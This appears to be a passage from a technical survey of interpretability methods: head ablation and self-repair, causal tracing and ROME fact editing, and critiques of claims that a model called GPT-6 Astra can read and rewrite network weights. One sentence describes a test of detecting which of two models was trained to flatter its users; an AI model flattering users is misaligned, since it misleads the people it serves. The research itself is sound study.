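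In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the model made up for the loss. This repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the logit ended up higher than before. Normalization accounted for part of the repair, sometimes restoring as much as 30% of the head's direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a logit of 10, everything else contributes 8, and removing the head makes the final stream vector 5% smaller. The last normalization step divides by that size, so the other contributions rise from 8 to 8.42 even though no other head has taken over the removed head's function. The logit then falls by 1.58 instead of 2.

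Rushing and Nanda found a second cause. Some neurons normally suppress the token the head promotes, and they suppress it less when the head is removed. These neurons aren't a backup in the ordinary sense either, because they don't copy the name or recall the fact themselves. A high repair figure shows that the ablation understates the head's contribution, but it doesn't show that the model contains a spare copy of the head's function.

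Researchers can measure what a head normally contributes by removing it while holding later parts at their original activations. An ordinary ablation lets later parts respond, so it measures how well the model works without the head. Confusing the two measurements is a common way to misjudge a part's importance. If an ordinary ablation does lasting damage, the part is essential by that measure, provided the replacement activation was reasonable. Little or no damage is much weaker evidence that the part is unimportant, because later parts may have compensated for its removal.

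### Edits: finding a fact and changing it

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and others tried this with two methods: causal tracing to find the place and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make the change. For a sentence like "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
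2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability falls.
3. Keep the noise but restore one activation to its recorded value. The more the probability recovers, the more that activation matters.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single stream vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered as much as 8.7 points. Around that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered more than restoring attention outputs. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

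ROME then edits an MLP's output matrix $W$. It treats the neuron activations at the subject's last token as a key $k$, and finds an output vector $v$ that would make the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k},$$

where $C$ describes which activations usually occur together. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. If the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable, another key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to $k$ gets only 10% of the change, so unrelated facts should mostly survive. The method could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when a prompt worded the question differently.

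This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that causal tracing had found the right place. In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that edits to GPT-J don't work best in the layers where tracing places each fact. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in how well an edit replaced the old answer, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised that by only about 0.1 percentage points. Some layers are good places to edit whichever fact is involved. In a few variants of the task, tracing helped, but only a little.

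The two results are compatible, because a model's answer can depend on information in one place while an edit elsewhere overrides it. Hase's result therefore removes the main reason for thinking that a successful edit confirms the places causal tracing finds, but it doesn't prove that those places are wrong.

Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found in 2025 that the best edits at randomly chosen places in a model could steer it as well as training the whole model. A successful edit at a chosen place is therefore little evidence that the place was the right one. However, Phillip Guo and others reported in 2024 that some kinds of localisation help. To make a model forget or replace a fact, they trained only the MLPs that seem to look up facts. Compared with choosing parts by their effect on the output, this made the change hold up better when questions came in a different format, and made the old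 fact harder to relearn.

A successful edit, such as the one VPD's developers made to emoticons, shows that the changed weights can control a behaviour. It is evidence of where the behaviour comes from only if similar edits to other weights work less well. Edits are most informative when researchers also predicted their effects beforehand, including effects on prompts not used to choose the weights.

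### GPT-6 Astra's edits to other networks

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that frontier language models can directly read and rewrite the weights of neural networks. If so, many of the difficulties in finding units might matter less, because an AI could inspect the weights and describe what they do.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra was given the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, without any tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra answered Breakout with 99% confidence, and it was right about all four games tested. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input belonged to a known square of a 10-by-10 grid. The first layer has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights, so about 93%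 of all the weights connect directly to a labelled square. Goedecke used three lines of code to turn these first-layer weights into a map of the squares that matter. In the map for Breakout, the player's squares form a line along the bottom.

This ability is real, but it avoids the hardest part of reading a language model, which is interpreting intermediate activations that nobody has labelled. It isn't limited to the strongest models, since *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports it in a much smaller one. In *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra identified copying heads from the weights of three small language models, and they exactly matched the heads found by measurement. This is good evidence that some units can be found from weights, although Astra used an already published method. When asked which of two models had been trained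 to flatter its users, Astra failed in all four attempts from weights alone. It succeeded in all three attempts when it could also see attention patterns, but that would happen by chance one time in eight.

The best-known experiment asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at maths without training it. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results:

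| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra did this by writing Python programs, not by looking at the raw numbers, and it could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems (Honnibal, 2026, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*). It took 158 turns and 20.3 hours, including nearly five hours waiting for a service to come back. The outcome varied with the number of batches. According to Maier, the attempt with 25 batches reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, and the team ran each version once.

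Astra had noticed that the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. It wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction $d$ in the residual stream associated with looping. It then subtracted multiples of $d$ from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers, 15 and 19, according to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*. The stream has 1,024 entries, so this changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $c_k$ the multiple subtracted from its output weights, each layer's output changes by

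$$-\Big(\sum_k c_k a_k\Big)\,d .$$

The edit therefore pushes the stream along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activations. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the edit is a form of activation steering, which researchers were already using. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) got the same effect by changing an eighth as many weights, using a standard optimisation method that took about a minute per run.

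Goedecke argues that the edit stopped the model from looping and did not teach it any maths. He says the loops started after 32,000 tokens, but 32,768 tokens was the test's limit on answer length. His main argument still holds. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Takehi's team also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra could raise its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This result supports the same explanation, and the team itself says the edit removed an obstacle.

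Weakening one direction reduced looping, as Astra's description of the fault predicted, but this doesn't show that the fault lies in layers 15 and 19. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, and found that the changes were concentrated in the first three layers. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered, but the effective choices included weights far from the ones Astra had changed.

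The edits in the early layers also had a simple effect, since adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model's residual stream worked as well as an edit to one coordinate in each of those layers. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's tests, and combining it with a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit raised this to 62.2%, so the two edits evidently don't do exactly the same thing. Looping may have several causes, or a single cause that neither edit removes completely, but we can't tell which from the scores.
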